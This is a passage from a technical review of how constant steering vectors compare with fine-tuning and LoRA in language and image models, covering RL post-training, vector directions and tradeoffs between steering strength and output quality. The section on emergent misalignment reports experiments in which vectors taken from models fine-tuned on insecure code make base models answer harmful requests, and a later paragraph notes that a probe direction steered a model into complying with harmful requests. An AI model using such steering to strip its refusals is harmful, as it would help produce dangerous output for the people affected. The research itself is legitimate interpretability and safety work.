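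These figures are less impressive than they look, because an untrained LoRA with random weights scored 0.84 on the same cosine. Activations tend to have a large component in common, so almost any fixed matrix maps them to vectors that point in similar directions, as in the earlier example where we added 9 to the first entry of every input. This may also partly explain the nearly parallel vectors in Gemma.

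A more informative test is to remove one part and see what the model can still do. Replacing the LoRA's contribution at each matrix with its mean preserved 85% of the models' gain in accuracy. Subtracting the mean and leaving the rest preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing this shared part preserved 75% and 84%. On these tasks, then, either part alone can produce most of the gain.

The constant shift matters more for traits such as answering in French or talking like a pirate. The mean alone kept 88% of the gain for these traits, while the LoRA without its mean kept 33%.

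The mean can make up more of what an update adds to the activations without producing more of the gain. For weight changes trained without the low-rank limit, the mean made up 95% of the squared length of what the update added, compared with 90% for LoRA on the same behaviours. But on the traits, the mean alone kept only 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for LoRA.

They then trained one constant vector per layer directly on the tasks. Average accuracy over the 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for the LoRA. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 trained parameters, while the LoRA had 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8%, but with a budget of 500 training steps, so this result doesn't show that constant vectors are better in general. In experiments by Adila and colleagues, constant vectors scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning.

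### Image and video generators

Image generators are a harder test because a good picture depends on the details of the prompt. A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step it predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the noisy image. Developers often improve such models with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs, such as images that spell the requested words correctly, show the right objects, or score well on a model of human taste.

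*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* measures how much of the improvement from RL fixed vectors can reproduce. For each of eight public RL-tuned models, it freezes the base model and adds vectors to the outputs of its blocks. The vectors are the same for every prompt, every random seed and every token of a given type. They differ between blocks, between early and late denoising steps and, in some models, between image and text tokens. Models that run both with and without the prompt get separate vectors for each run. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total, 65 times fewer than the RL-tuned LoRA.

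To fit the vectors, the team generated images with the RL-tuned model and added noise back to them. They then ran both models on the noisy images and adjusted the vectors s to minimise the average of

‖velocity(base + s) − velocity(RL-tuned)‖²

This does not use the reward. The baseline is a set of mean-difference vectors, each of which is the average change in one block's output. The table shows how much of the RL-tuned model's gain in reward each kind of vector recovered.

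| Base model | Reward | Mean-difference vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Same, RL without a penalty for drifting from the base | Human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Right objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
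| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Visual reasoning rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

There is less evidence for video models. Of the six RL-tuned video models examined, only these two had clearly improved on the reward, so only they had a gain to recover.

On the image models, a LoRA fitted in the same way and with as many parameters did no better than the vectors, even though its shift can vary with the input.

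The team also trained the vectors directly with RL, starting from zero and without using the RL-tuned model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, these vectors achieved 103.6% of the gain from ordinary RL tuning in human preference and 104.6% of the gain in correct text. In a small study, 25 people liked the resulting images about as much as those of the RL-tuned models. Better constant vectors therefore exist for these two rewards, so the fitted vectors fall short because of how they were fitted.

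### Why fitting beats averaging

The average is the constant closest to the changes in the activations. But a model's score depends on its output, and some changes in the activations affect the output far more than others. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation for input x by δ(x), and let J(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. To first order, the constant s that best matches the fine-tuned output minimises the average of

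‖J(x)δ(x) − J(x)s‖²

The solution is

s = (E[JᵀJ])⁻¹ E[JᵀJδ]

where E is an average over inputs. This is a weighted average of the shifts, in which a shift counts for more if the output is sensitive to it. It equals the plain average if J is the same for every input.

For instance, take two inputs whose activations are single numbers. Fine-tuning shifts the first activation by 0 and the second by 2. The output is three times as sensitive to the activation on the second input as on the first.

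| | Output change, input 1 | Output change, input 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 6 | – |
| Plain average, s = 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Fitted constant, s = 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Here the plain average is too small. The averaged vectors for human preference on Stable Diffusion were also too short, though they pointed in nearly the right direction. Rescaling them to the length of the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors.

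With more than one dimension, the weighting can also change the direction. For correct text, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction. The fitted vectors kept 96% of their gain after their components along the averaged vectors were removed.

### How one shift gives different pictures

The vectors contain no information about the prompt, yet they help the model write "OPEN" on one sign and "CLOSED" on another. The information about which word to write must therefore come from the frozen base model, which in Stable Diffusion supplies it mostly through attention.

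In this model, image tokens attend to both image and text tokens. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to the text. Suppose the steering vectors shift every text token's key by δ_k and every text token's value by δ_v. In one attention head of width d, the share becomes m′, where

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q · δ_k/√d)

and the head's output changes by

(m′ − m)(ō_text − ō_image) + m′δ_v

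Here q is the image token's query, and ō_text and ō_image are the averages of the text and image values, weighted by attention.

Suppose two image tokens each give half their attention to the text. If q · δ_k/√d is 1.1 for the first token, the odds that it attends to text triple, and the text's share of its attention rises to 75%. If the second token's query is perpendicular to δ_k, the text's share stays at 50%. The first token's output therefore moves toward ō_text by a quarter of the gap between ō_image and ō_text, and ō_text depends on the words in the prompt. The same shift applied to every text token can thus make certain parts of the image follow the prompt more closely, for any prompt.

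The formula is exact only if the shifts are still constant when they reach the attention head. In practice, normalisation layers make them vary somewhat between tokens.

The team checked this route by giving the image tokens the base model's text keys and values while leaving the vectors in place everywhere else. This preserved only 20.5% of the gain in correct text and 10.5% of the gain in human preference. The same replacement in the RL-tuned models preserved 26.4% and 24.5%, respectively. So the RL-tuned weights and the fixed vectors depend on the same connection between text and image.

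### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Language models give similar results. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train one vector per layer on mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Base | Full fine-tuning | Constant vectors | LoRA, rank 4 |
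|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |

Constant vectors scored within seven points of full fine-tuning in every case. On MATH, a harder set of problems, they ranged from 5.3 points below full fine-tuning to 6.9 points above it. On GSM8K, LoRA closed most of the remaining gap in three models, which suggests that an input-dependent shift helps a little.

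The paper concludes that RL amplifies reasoning skills the base model already has. But its argument partly assumes this, because it takes for granted that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, which is most of what it sets out to show. The rise from 0.6% to 73.8% also exaggerates how much the model's reasoning improved, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box, and a base model may often fail to do that even when its answer is right.

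A follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector in one layer at a time. In Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, a vector in the last layer alone closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answers raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

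Much of the gain from that one vector therefore comes from a good first word. Vectors in other layers do more than improve the first word. The one in the second-to-last layer works mainly through the MLP and raises the probability of words such as "calculations" and of the symbols that begin a Python comment. No vector in a single layer performed as well as vectors in all layers together.

Sinii and colleagues also followed the shifts through later layers. One layer after the vector was added, the change in Qwen's activations was still nearly the same for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. It became less uniform in later layers, but the similarity never fell below 0.3. So if fine-tuning changes a model's activations differently from token to token at a late layer, the cause could still be a constant shift at an earlier one.

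### Broad misbehaviour from an averaged difference

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether an averaged difference in activations is enough to cause it.

The team fine-tuned models on insecure code and ran the fine-tuned and base models on the same 6,000 programming requests. They averaged the difference in activations over the tokens of each prompt and then over the prompts. In Qwen 3.5 27B, they added three times this average to the base model's activations at four middle layers, while it processed the prompt and wrote the first few tokens. The layers differ between models. The models answered harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and the table gives the percentage of answers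 that a language model judged both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Base with steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The steered models misbehaved more than the fine-tuned ones in all six cases. For Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning did not increase harmful answers on this benchmark, but steering with vectors taken from the fine-tuned models did. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

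The steered model behaves differently from the fine-tuned one. It sometimes answers requests that the fine-tuned model refuses, and it inserts less irrelevant code into its answers. Its behaviour also depends on scaling the vectors up. As with the image generators, the plain average seems to have been too weak. In a separate test on Qwen 3.5 27B, adding the average difference at its natural size produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. At 2.5 times that size the figure was 37.4%, and at five times the text was mostly incoherent. Adding vectors at four neighbouring layers probably makes the total shift larger still, because the residual stream carries each addition forward.

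The choice of benchmark also limits what can be concluded about emergent misalignment from the experiment. The most striking result in the original work was that models gave disturbing answers to innocent questions. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so a high score mainly shows that the model has stopped refusing. That may be easier to cause, since earlier work cited in the paper found that even random vectors can weaken refusal.

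### The same score is not the same function

Two models can get the same score by doing different things. In the image experiments, one can check for this by comparing the velocities that the models predict. On Stable Diffusion, the fitted vectors recovered 94.4% of the gain in correct text but closed only 68.9% of the squared difference in velocity between the base and RL-tuned models. For human preference, they recovered 90.8% of the gain and closed 88.4% of the difference. The 111.9% on Wan2.1 is another sign of an imperfect copy, because an exact copy would score 100%. The errors happened to raise the reward.

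Still, the resemblance extends beyond the score. Training Stable Diffusion for human preference had the unwanted side effect of making its images less colourful and more alike. The RL-tuned model kept 55% of the base model's colour variation and 52% of its diversity for a given prompt. With the fitted vectors, the base model kept 54% and 52%.

For language models, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compares which questions LoRA and constant vectors get right. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method typically also got 82% right, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two LoRAs trained with different random seeds agreed to the same extent. So on these benchmarks, replacing a LoRA with constant vectors has about as much effect on which questions the model can answer as retraining the LoRA with a different seed. But most of the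 questions are multiple choice, and two models can pick the same option for different reasons.

Even a perfect match would not show that the fine-tuned model itself works by a constant shift. The LoRAs that kept 61% of their gain without their shared part are a counterexample.

### What a constant shift cannot easily teach

Most of the successes above involve tasks the base model could plausibly do already, such as writing words in a picture or solving school mathematics problems. If constant vectors only bring out existing abilities, they should do worse when fine-tuning has to teach something new.

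Unlike in the RL experiments, an input-dependent shift had a clear advantage over a constant one when an image generator was fine-tuned to draw new subjects. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of a person or object so that it can draw that subject in other scenes. In the work on RL-tuned generators, a DreamBooth LoRA was trained for each of six invented people, and constant vectors were fitted to each LoRA. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in facial similarity, while an input-dependent LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81–91%. In tests with other subjects, the vectors captured the general appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

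Language models show the same pattern when they have to learn an arbitrary rule. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* includes a letter cipher and a lookup table of 26 words, which the model could not have learned in pre-training. The shared part of a LoRA kept 84% of the gain on the cipher but only 64% on the lookup table, the lowest percentage on any of the 26 benchmarks. For rules the model could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input, it kept 92% on average.

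But constant vectors trained directly on the lookup table did learn it. One vector per layer adds up to tens of thousands of numbers, which is plenty for 26 words. So the success of a constant shift does not prove that the base model already had the knowledge. The paper therefore proposes also testing whether the vectors work on inputs that were not in the training data. A memorised table fails this test because the unseen entries can't be predicted from the seen ones.

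The clearest evidence comes from models early in pre-training. The team trained published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, each saved at a different point in pre-training, to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems.

| Pre-training so far | Writing systems learned with LoRA | With constant vectors | With only the LoRA's shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion tokens | 40–42 | 7–8 | 0 |
| 105 billion tokens | not given separately; about the same as constant vectors | 38–41 | 37–40 |

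After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, the model could still learn to use nearly all of these scripts with the LoRA, but the LoRA worked entirely through shifts that depended on the input. By 105 billion tokens, a constant shift was enough. The model had presumably learned the scripts by then, so fine-tuning only had to select one.

Learning many new facts should be harder still for constant vectors, although the evidence is indirect. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, taught Qwen 3 4B anonymised geographic facts from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, using LoRAs of rank 8 to 64. The low-rank LoRAs learned fewer facts. Higher ranks helped the model recall the facts when the question was reworded, but damaged its other abilities more. Rank mattered less for mathematics, which pre-training already supports.

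Zheng and colleagues did not test constant vectors, which have far fewer parameters than even a low-rank LoRA. On the 17 tasks where constant vectors matched LoRA, raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed average accuracy by only 0.3 points. Those tasks evidently need very little capacity, so the results on them are weak evidence of how well constant vectors would work with thousands of new facts.

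## Do weights and activations lead to the same direction?

Constant shifts can often reproduce much of what fine-tuning does. Contrasting prompts or worked examples can also yield a constant shift for the same behaviour, without fine-tuning. If all these methods worked through one internal direction, their vectors should point roughly the same way. They do in some experiments, but in others, vectors that produce much the same behaviour are almost at right angles.

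### How to compare two directions

The fine-tuning shift is the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the same texts. The context shift is the average difference between the base model's activations with and without the context. Both vectors should come from the same layer and token position, since later layers may use the same direction differently. One then computes their cosine similarity and steers the base model with each vector to see whether that vector causes the behaviour.

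The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. 95% of random pairs therefore have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, and even a cosine of 0.1 would be very unlikely by chance.

That baseline is too lenient because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 200 prompts and found only about 60 directions along which its activations varied by more than a small threshold. With 200 prompts, they could have found at most 199. If shifts were random but varied only along 60 directions, and equally along each, the cosine between two shifts would have a standard deviation of 0.13. An unrelated shift from the same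 model is therefore a better control than a random vector.

### A fine-tune and a context that mostly agree

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It studies *caving*, or giving a wrong answer because the prompt hints at it, for instance with "I think the answer is B". On the test questions, in chat format, the base model (Llama 3.1 8B) chose the hinted answer 18% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on 939,000 assistant examples chose it 78% of the time.

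They computed the fine-tuning shift at the last token before the answer, on multiple-choice questions without hints. For the context shift, they put eight turns of ordinary assistant dialogue before the same questions. The cosine between the two shifts was 0.64 at layer 12 and 0.72 at layer 14. They then added each vector to the base model and measured the percentage of the time it chose the hinted answer.

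| Vector added to the base model | Layer 12 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 18 | 17 |
| Context shift | 53 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning shift | 87 | 88 |

Another measurement by Gupta and colleagues weakens this evidence for a shared direction. They also measured the fine-tuning shift on general prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. The cosine between this shift and the original fine-tuning shift was 0.70 at one layer and 0.68 at the other, about the same as for the context shift, yet the general-prompt shift raised caving only to 28%. They conclude that the cosine alone "tells us little".

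When two vectors have a cosine of 0.7, only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The perpendicular part is about as long as the shared part, so it can produce the effect or cancel it.

It is also unclear how specific these vectors are to caving, since the prompts used to compute them contained no hints. In chat format, the base model rarely answers a multiple-choice question correctly even without a hint. The shift may mostly get it to answer such questions at all, after which it follows hints as it already does in plain text. The vector also doesn't reproduce the whole fine-tune. Without hints, the steered model answered 40% of the questions correctly, while the fine-tuned model answered 79% correctly.

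When Gupta and colleagues copied the fine-tuned model's first twelve layers into the base model, caving rose from 21% to 90% on another set of questions. Changing the weights below layer 12 can thus have much the same effect on this behaviour as adding a vector at layer 12.

### Directions that hardly overlap

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. They compared three ways of choosing one direction for each block, using four models and 11 tasks, such as writing code in C++ and making a negative film review positive. One direction came from a probe, a classifier trained to tell prompts that contain a concept from prompts that don't. The other two came from rank-one adapters trained on ten example answers. One adapter was a LoRA on the last MLP matrix, and the other was ReFT, which changes the activations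 directly.

The probe's direction had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.01 to 0.05 with the LoRA's direction and 0.01 to 0.03 with ReFT's, depending on the task and model. Random pairs in spaces of these sizes should average about 0.01 to 0.02, so many of these directions were no more alike than random ones. Even the LoRA and ReFT directions, which came from the same examples and loss, had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.19 on any task. Yet the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. The main exception was getting the model to comply with harmful requests, where steering with the probe's direction worked but the adapters failed.

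The two experiments measure different things, so this result conflicts with the one on caving less than it seems to. Gupta and colleagues measure the total shift at a layer, which includes the effects of all earlier weight changes. Hsu and colleagues compare what a LoRA writes at each block separately. Later layers transform what the LoRA writes, so several small additions could combine into a total shift along the probe's direction even if none of them pointed that way when the LoRA wrote it.

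The LoRA directions were also poor detectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hsu and colleagues tested whether they could tell if a prompt contained the concept by projecting its activation onto a single direction. Averaged over blocks and tasks, they were right 95% of the time with the probe's direction, 72% with the LoRA's, and 67% with a random one. The test used the direction that the LoRA writes, which training selects for its effect on later layers. A direction can have that effect without being the one the model normally uses to represent the concept.

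*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, which studies models that infer a hidden city or function, reports a similar result for vectors trained from scratch. If "City 12345" is really London, the obvious vector is the average activation for "London" over many texts minus the average for the codename. This vector works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. In the tests on functions, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on one function, differing only in the random seed, also gave vectors with low similarity to each other.

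If the model had a single direction for each concept and training had to find it, the five runs should have produced the same direction. In subliminal learning, the student's vector grows similar to the teacher's, but the training text comes from a model already shifted in that direction, which favours one direction much more strongly.

### Why different vectors can act alike

To first order, adding v changes the model's output scores by J(x)v, where J(x) is again the derivative of the output with respect to the steered activation. Two vectors v and w therefore have the same effect on the input x if

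J(x)(v − w) = 0

This means that the difference between v and w has no effect on the later layers' output, even if each vector has an effect by itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath use this to argue that one cannot recover a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. If adding some direction n doesn't change the later layers' output, then v + n, v + 2n and so on all work as well as v.

Two vectors can look equivalent in an experiment even if they produce different outputs. Researchers usually measure one score, such as how formal a text is. If g is the gradient of that score, adding a vector v changes the score by g · v. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the vectors that change the score by the same amount form a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions. For example, if g = (1, −1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1) both change the score by 1.

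| Vector | Effect g · v | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 1 | −0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |

The second vector is at a right angle to (1, 0) and the third points partly backwards, but both have the same effect as (1, 0). The fourth is the most similar to (1, 0) but has no effect, much like the vector from general prompts that barely raised caving. This may also be why training runs produce different vectors. A loss that rewards only the effect does little to favor one point on the surface over another.

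Real models behave somewhat like this. Venkatesh and Kurapath made two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One was the mean difference in activations between contrasting prompts, and the other was the main axis along which the activations varied. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either gave similar trait scores, which differed on average by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

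However, similar trait scores do not mean similar outputs. In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added to v a perpendicular vector of the same length, which changed the scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as v itself had. They still count this result as support for equivalence, because replacing v with a random vector changed the scores more. But replacing v removes one vector and adds another, so the total change is about √2 times as long as the added perpendicular vector. From length alone, we would expect adding the perpendicular vector to have 0.71 times the effect of replacing v, and in Qwen the measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. The later layers evidently respond to these perpendicular directions, though not in ways that the trait classifiers detect.

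The argument also has a gap because J(x) depends on the input. Two vectors are interchangeable in general only if their difference has no effect on the later layers' output for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate which directions have no effect by finding those along which the activations vary little, and acknowledge that they have not verified that the two sets of directions are the same.

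There is another way for an unlikely direction to work, which is to vary its strength. The steering method that Hsu and colleagues propose is

h → h + (c · h + c₀)d

where d is fixed in advance for each block, and training on example answers sets c and c₀. When d was random and the strength was constant, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 25% on the 11 tasks. With a random d and a learned strength it scored 63%, compared with 84% for the probe's direction and a learned strength. On six tasks, including mathematics and translation, random directions did about as well as the probe's. Here the learned strengths must carry most of the information about the task, since a random direction contains none. On tasks such as using elaborate vocabulary, random directions mostly failed, so the choice of direction still matters for some behaviours.

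If many vectors can have the same effect, it may be better to compare the effects. Park and Cho do this for image classifiers by comparing how fine-tuning changes image–name similarity, the same changes they reverse to remove a task. The average cosine between these changes was 0.47 for different models fine-tuned on the same task and 0.23 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks. The highest value between two tasks was 0.57, for two sets of satellite and aerial photos, while cars and scenes had −0.15. A task therefore changes the outputs in a recognisable way, even across models whose weight or activation vectors cannot be compared directly.

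### Does steering recreate the model's own activation?

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a function vector that makes a model perform a task, such as translation, also puts the model into the state that worked examples would have produced. They used one task in a Qwen model and another in a Llama model. For each of 64 queries per model, they wrote one prompt with correct examples and one with the answers shuffled between examples. They then tried to repair the shuffled run by changing the activation of its last token.

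The table shows how much each change raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. A value of 1 equals the gain from copying the last token's activations from the correct run at the chosen block and every later block.

| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at the chosen block only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
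| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The "natural difference" is the distance between the activations in the correct and shuffled runs. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore worked by pushing the activation much further than correct examples would have. The model's own activation, by contrast, had almost no effect at that block.

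To test how much the direction mattered, Shih and colleagues tried other vectors of the same length. In Llama, these had little effect or made performance worse. In Qwen, three other vectors, including the function vector for a different task, worked slightly better than the right one. A random vector was much weaker. Some of what looks like task-specific steering in Qwen may therefore come from a large push in any of several directions.

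Hendel and colleagues kept most of a full prompt's accuracy by overwriting one activation, which seems to conflict with these results. But they used the layer where overwriting worked best, and the prompt they altered contained no examples. Shih and colleagues chose blocks 7 and 8 because steering worked well there. The model may not have finished working out the task by then, and later blocks could still read the shuffled examples. As Shih and colleagues point out, the task state may form in later blocks or be spread over several activations. Their result shows that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at that block, but it doesn't rule out such a state elsewhere in the model.

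The same team also found a case where an edit does act like a change of state. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed the activation at one written state, without changing the text, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the new state. The model did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another.

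In the first version, a function vector also produced the intended next state 64% of the time. Its cosine similarity with the successful edit was only 0.25, and between 6% and 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that Shih and colleagues used for the edit. A random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length there. The function vector and the edit are therefore related, but most of the function vector lies outside those 16 directions.

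### Does fine-tuning reuse the in-context task vector?

A direct test would be to extract the function vector for a task, fine-tune the model on that task, extract the vector again, and compare both vectors with the fine-tuning shift. No published experiment seems to have done this. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) tracks function vectors before and after a model learns a new task, but it does so to explain why the model forgets other tasks.

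In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) come closest to testing this. They gave models the same examples either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, with the examples then left out of the prompt. The two sets of activations were fairly similar in the first and last layers but not in the middle ones, where in-context task vectors usually work best. They compared whole activations and not the shifts, so their results don't give the angle between a fine-tuning shift and an in-context vector. The mismatch is still notable because both versions started from the same base model, which should make whole activations look more alike.

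They then trained LoRAs to reproduce the activations from the run with examples, instead of the right answers. The resulting weight changes were almost orthogonal to those from ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy results are more informative, because unrelated low-rank changes would also be nearly orthogonal, and different weight changes can shift activations in similar ways. A Qwen model trained first to copy the activations and then fine-tuned on just four film reviews classified the sentiment of new ones with 90% accuracy, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning. The in-context activations evidently contained useful information that the model had not learned from ordinary fine-tuning on so few examples.

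The caving experiments point more towards reuse. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on only 200 ordinary assistant examples, and it began to cave in chat format. Resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 54–73% of the resulting wrong answers. When the eight turns of dialogue caused the caving instead, resetting six heads reversed 53%. Resetting random sets of heads had very little effect in either case. Fine-tuning and context therefore both seem to make the model use heads it already has. Copying the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into a fine-tuned model hardly changed its caving, so fine-tuning probably changes the activations that reach the heads more than the heads themselves.

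Directions for traits can survive fine-tuning too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes steering vectors for four traits, taken from checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B saved during pre-training. Even vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, although each trait's direction kept changing for part of pre-training. The chat model's later layers therefore still respond to the early directions. This doesn't show whether fine-tuning on one of those traits would shift activations along that trait's early directions.

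## Which gives better control of behaviour?

Vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects, so we also need to compare the methods by their results. In direct comparisons, changing the weights usually brings out a behaviour more strongly than steering does, especially when the goal is to produce several behaviours at once. But the gap depends heavily on the model and on how each method was tuned, and steering sometimes has the stronger effect.

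A fair comparison has to measure both how strongly each method changes behaviour and what it damages, because pushing a model hard enough towards flattery makes its output stop making sense.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues, who put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into one formula, also propose a way to separate the wanted effect from the damage. For a prompt such as "Write a short review for this restaurant", they take two matched answers. A₊ shows the target concept, for instance by praising the food, and A₋ shows the opposite. *Preference* is how strongly the model favours A₊ over A₋, and *utility* is its ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. They assume that the two are independent:

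P(A₊) = P(u) · P(+)

P(A₋) = P(u) · P(−)

Here P(u) is the probability of a valid answer, and P(+) and P(−) add up to 1. Dividing one line by the other removes P(u), and adding them leaves only P(u). This gives two scores:

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Suppose the base model gives the two reviews probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Its preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and its utility is about −3.2. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0001, preference rises to 3.4 and utility falls to −5.8. Steering has made praise much more likely relative to the other review, but it has also made both reviews far less likely.

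The utility score is only a proxy because it is based on two written answers, which are a tiny share of all the good ones. Utility therefore also falls if the model switches to a different review that is just as good.

Xu and colleagues changed Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B in three ways, each at a single layer. They trained the MLP's last matrix directly, trained a LoRA on the same matrix, or added a vector to the residual stream. They varied a multiplier m on each change, and all three produced similar curves. Preference grew in proportion to m at first, then gradually levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction, although a small nonzero m sometimes raised it slightly.

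Their explanation is that training prepares the later layers only for activations in a limited region. A small shift stays close to that region, while a large one takes the activation outside it, where the later layers no longer process it reliably. They write D(m) for the average reliability and model the curves as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

utility = β′ D(m) + b′

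The constant α measures how well the shift lines up with the model's own direction for the concept. The other constants set the starting point and how quickly reliability falls. Of these, m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative m. Utility has no αm term because the shift is assumed not to point along the direction for utility.

These formulas fit the measured curves well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. The explanation is plausible, but the good fit doesn't establish it. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves of this general shape, and the fits use only the model's outputs and m, without measuring how far the activations had moved from their usual region.

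If this explanation is right, it also accounts for the similarity between weight changes and steering. For any one input, raising m moves the activation at the changed matrix along a straight line, whether m multiplies a LoRA or a steering vector. The direction of that line varies between inputs only for the LoRA. In both cases, a large enough m pushes the activation outside the region it usually occupies.

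### Trained and untrained vectors

Xu and colleagues then scored the methods on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any of them is low. The unchanged models scored about 0.5.

| How they found the change | Gemma: weights | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: weights | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
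|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, no training | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning loss | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

Wu and colleagues designed the training method RePS for steering, and Xu and colleagues designed SPLIT. SPLIT trains on both the positive and the negative answer to keep utility high, and it adds a penalty whenever preference is below a chosen margin.

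On Qwen, the vector was the best form with every training method, and on Gemma no form was consistently best. Training made a bigger difference than form, with trained vectors scoring 0.4 to 0.7 points above the mean-difference vectors. Each score averages only 80 answers, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. Every change was in one layer, so the table doesn't show what fine-tuning the whole model could do.

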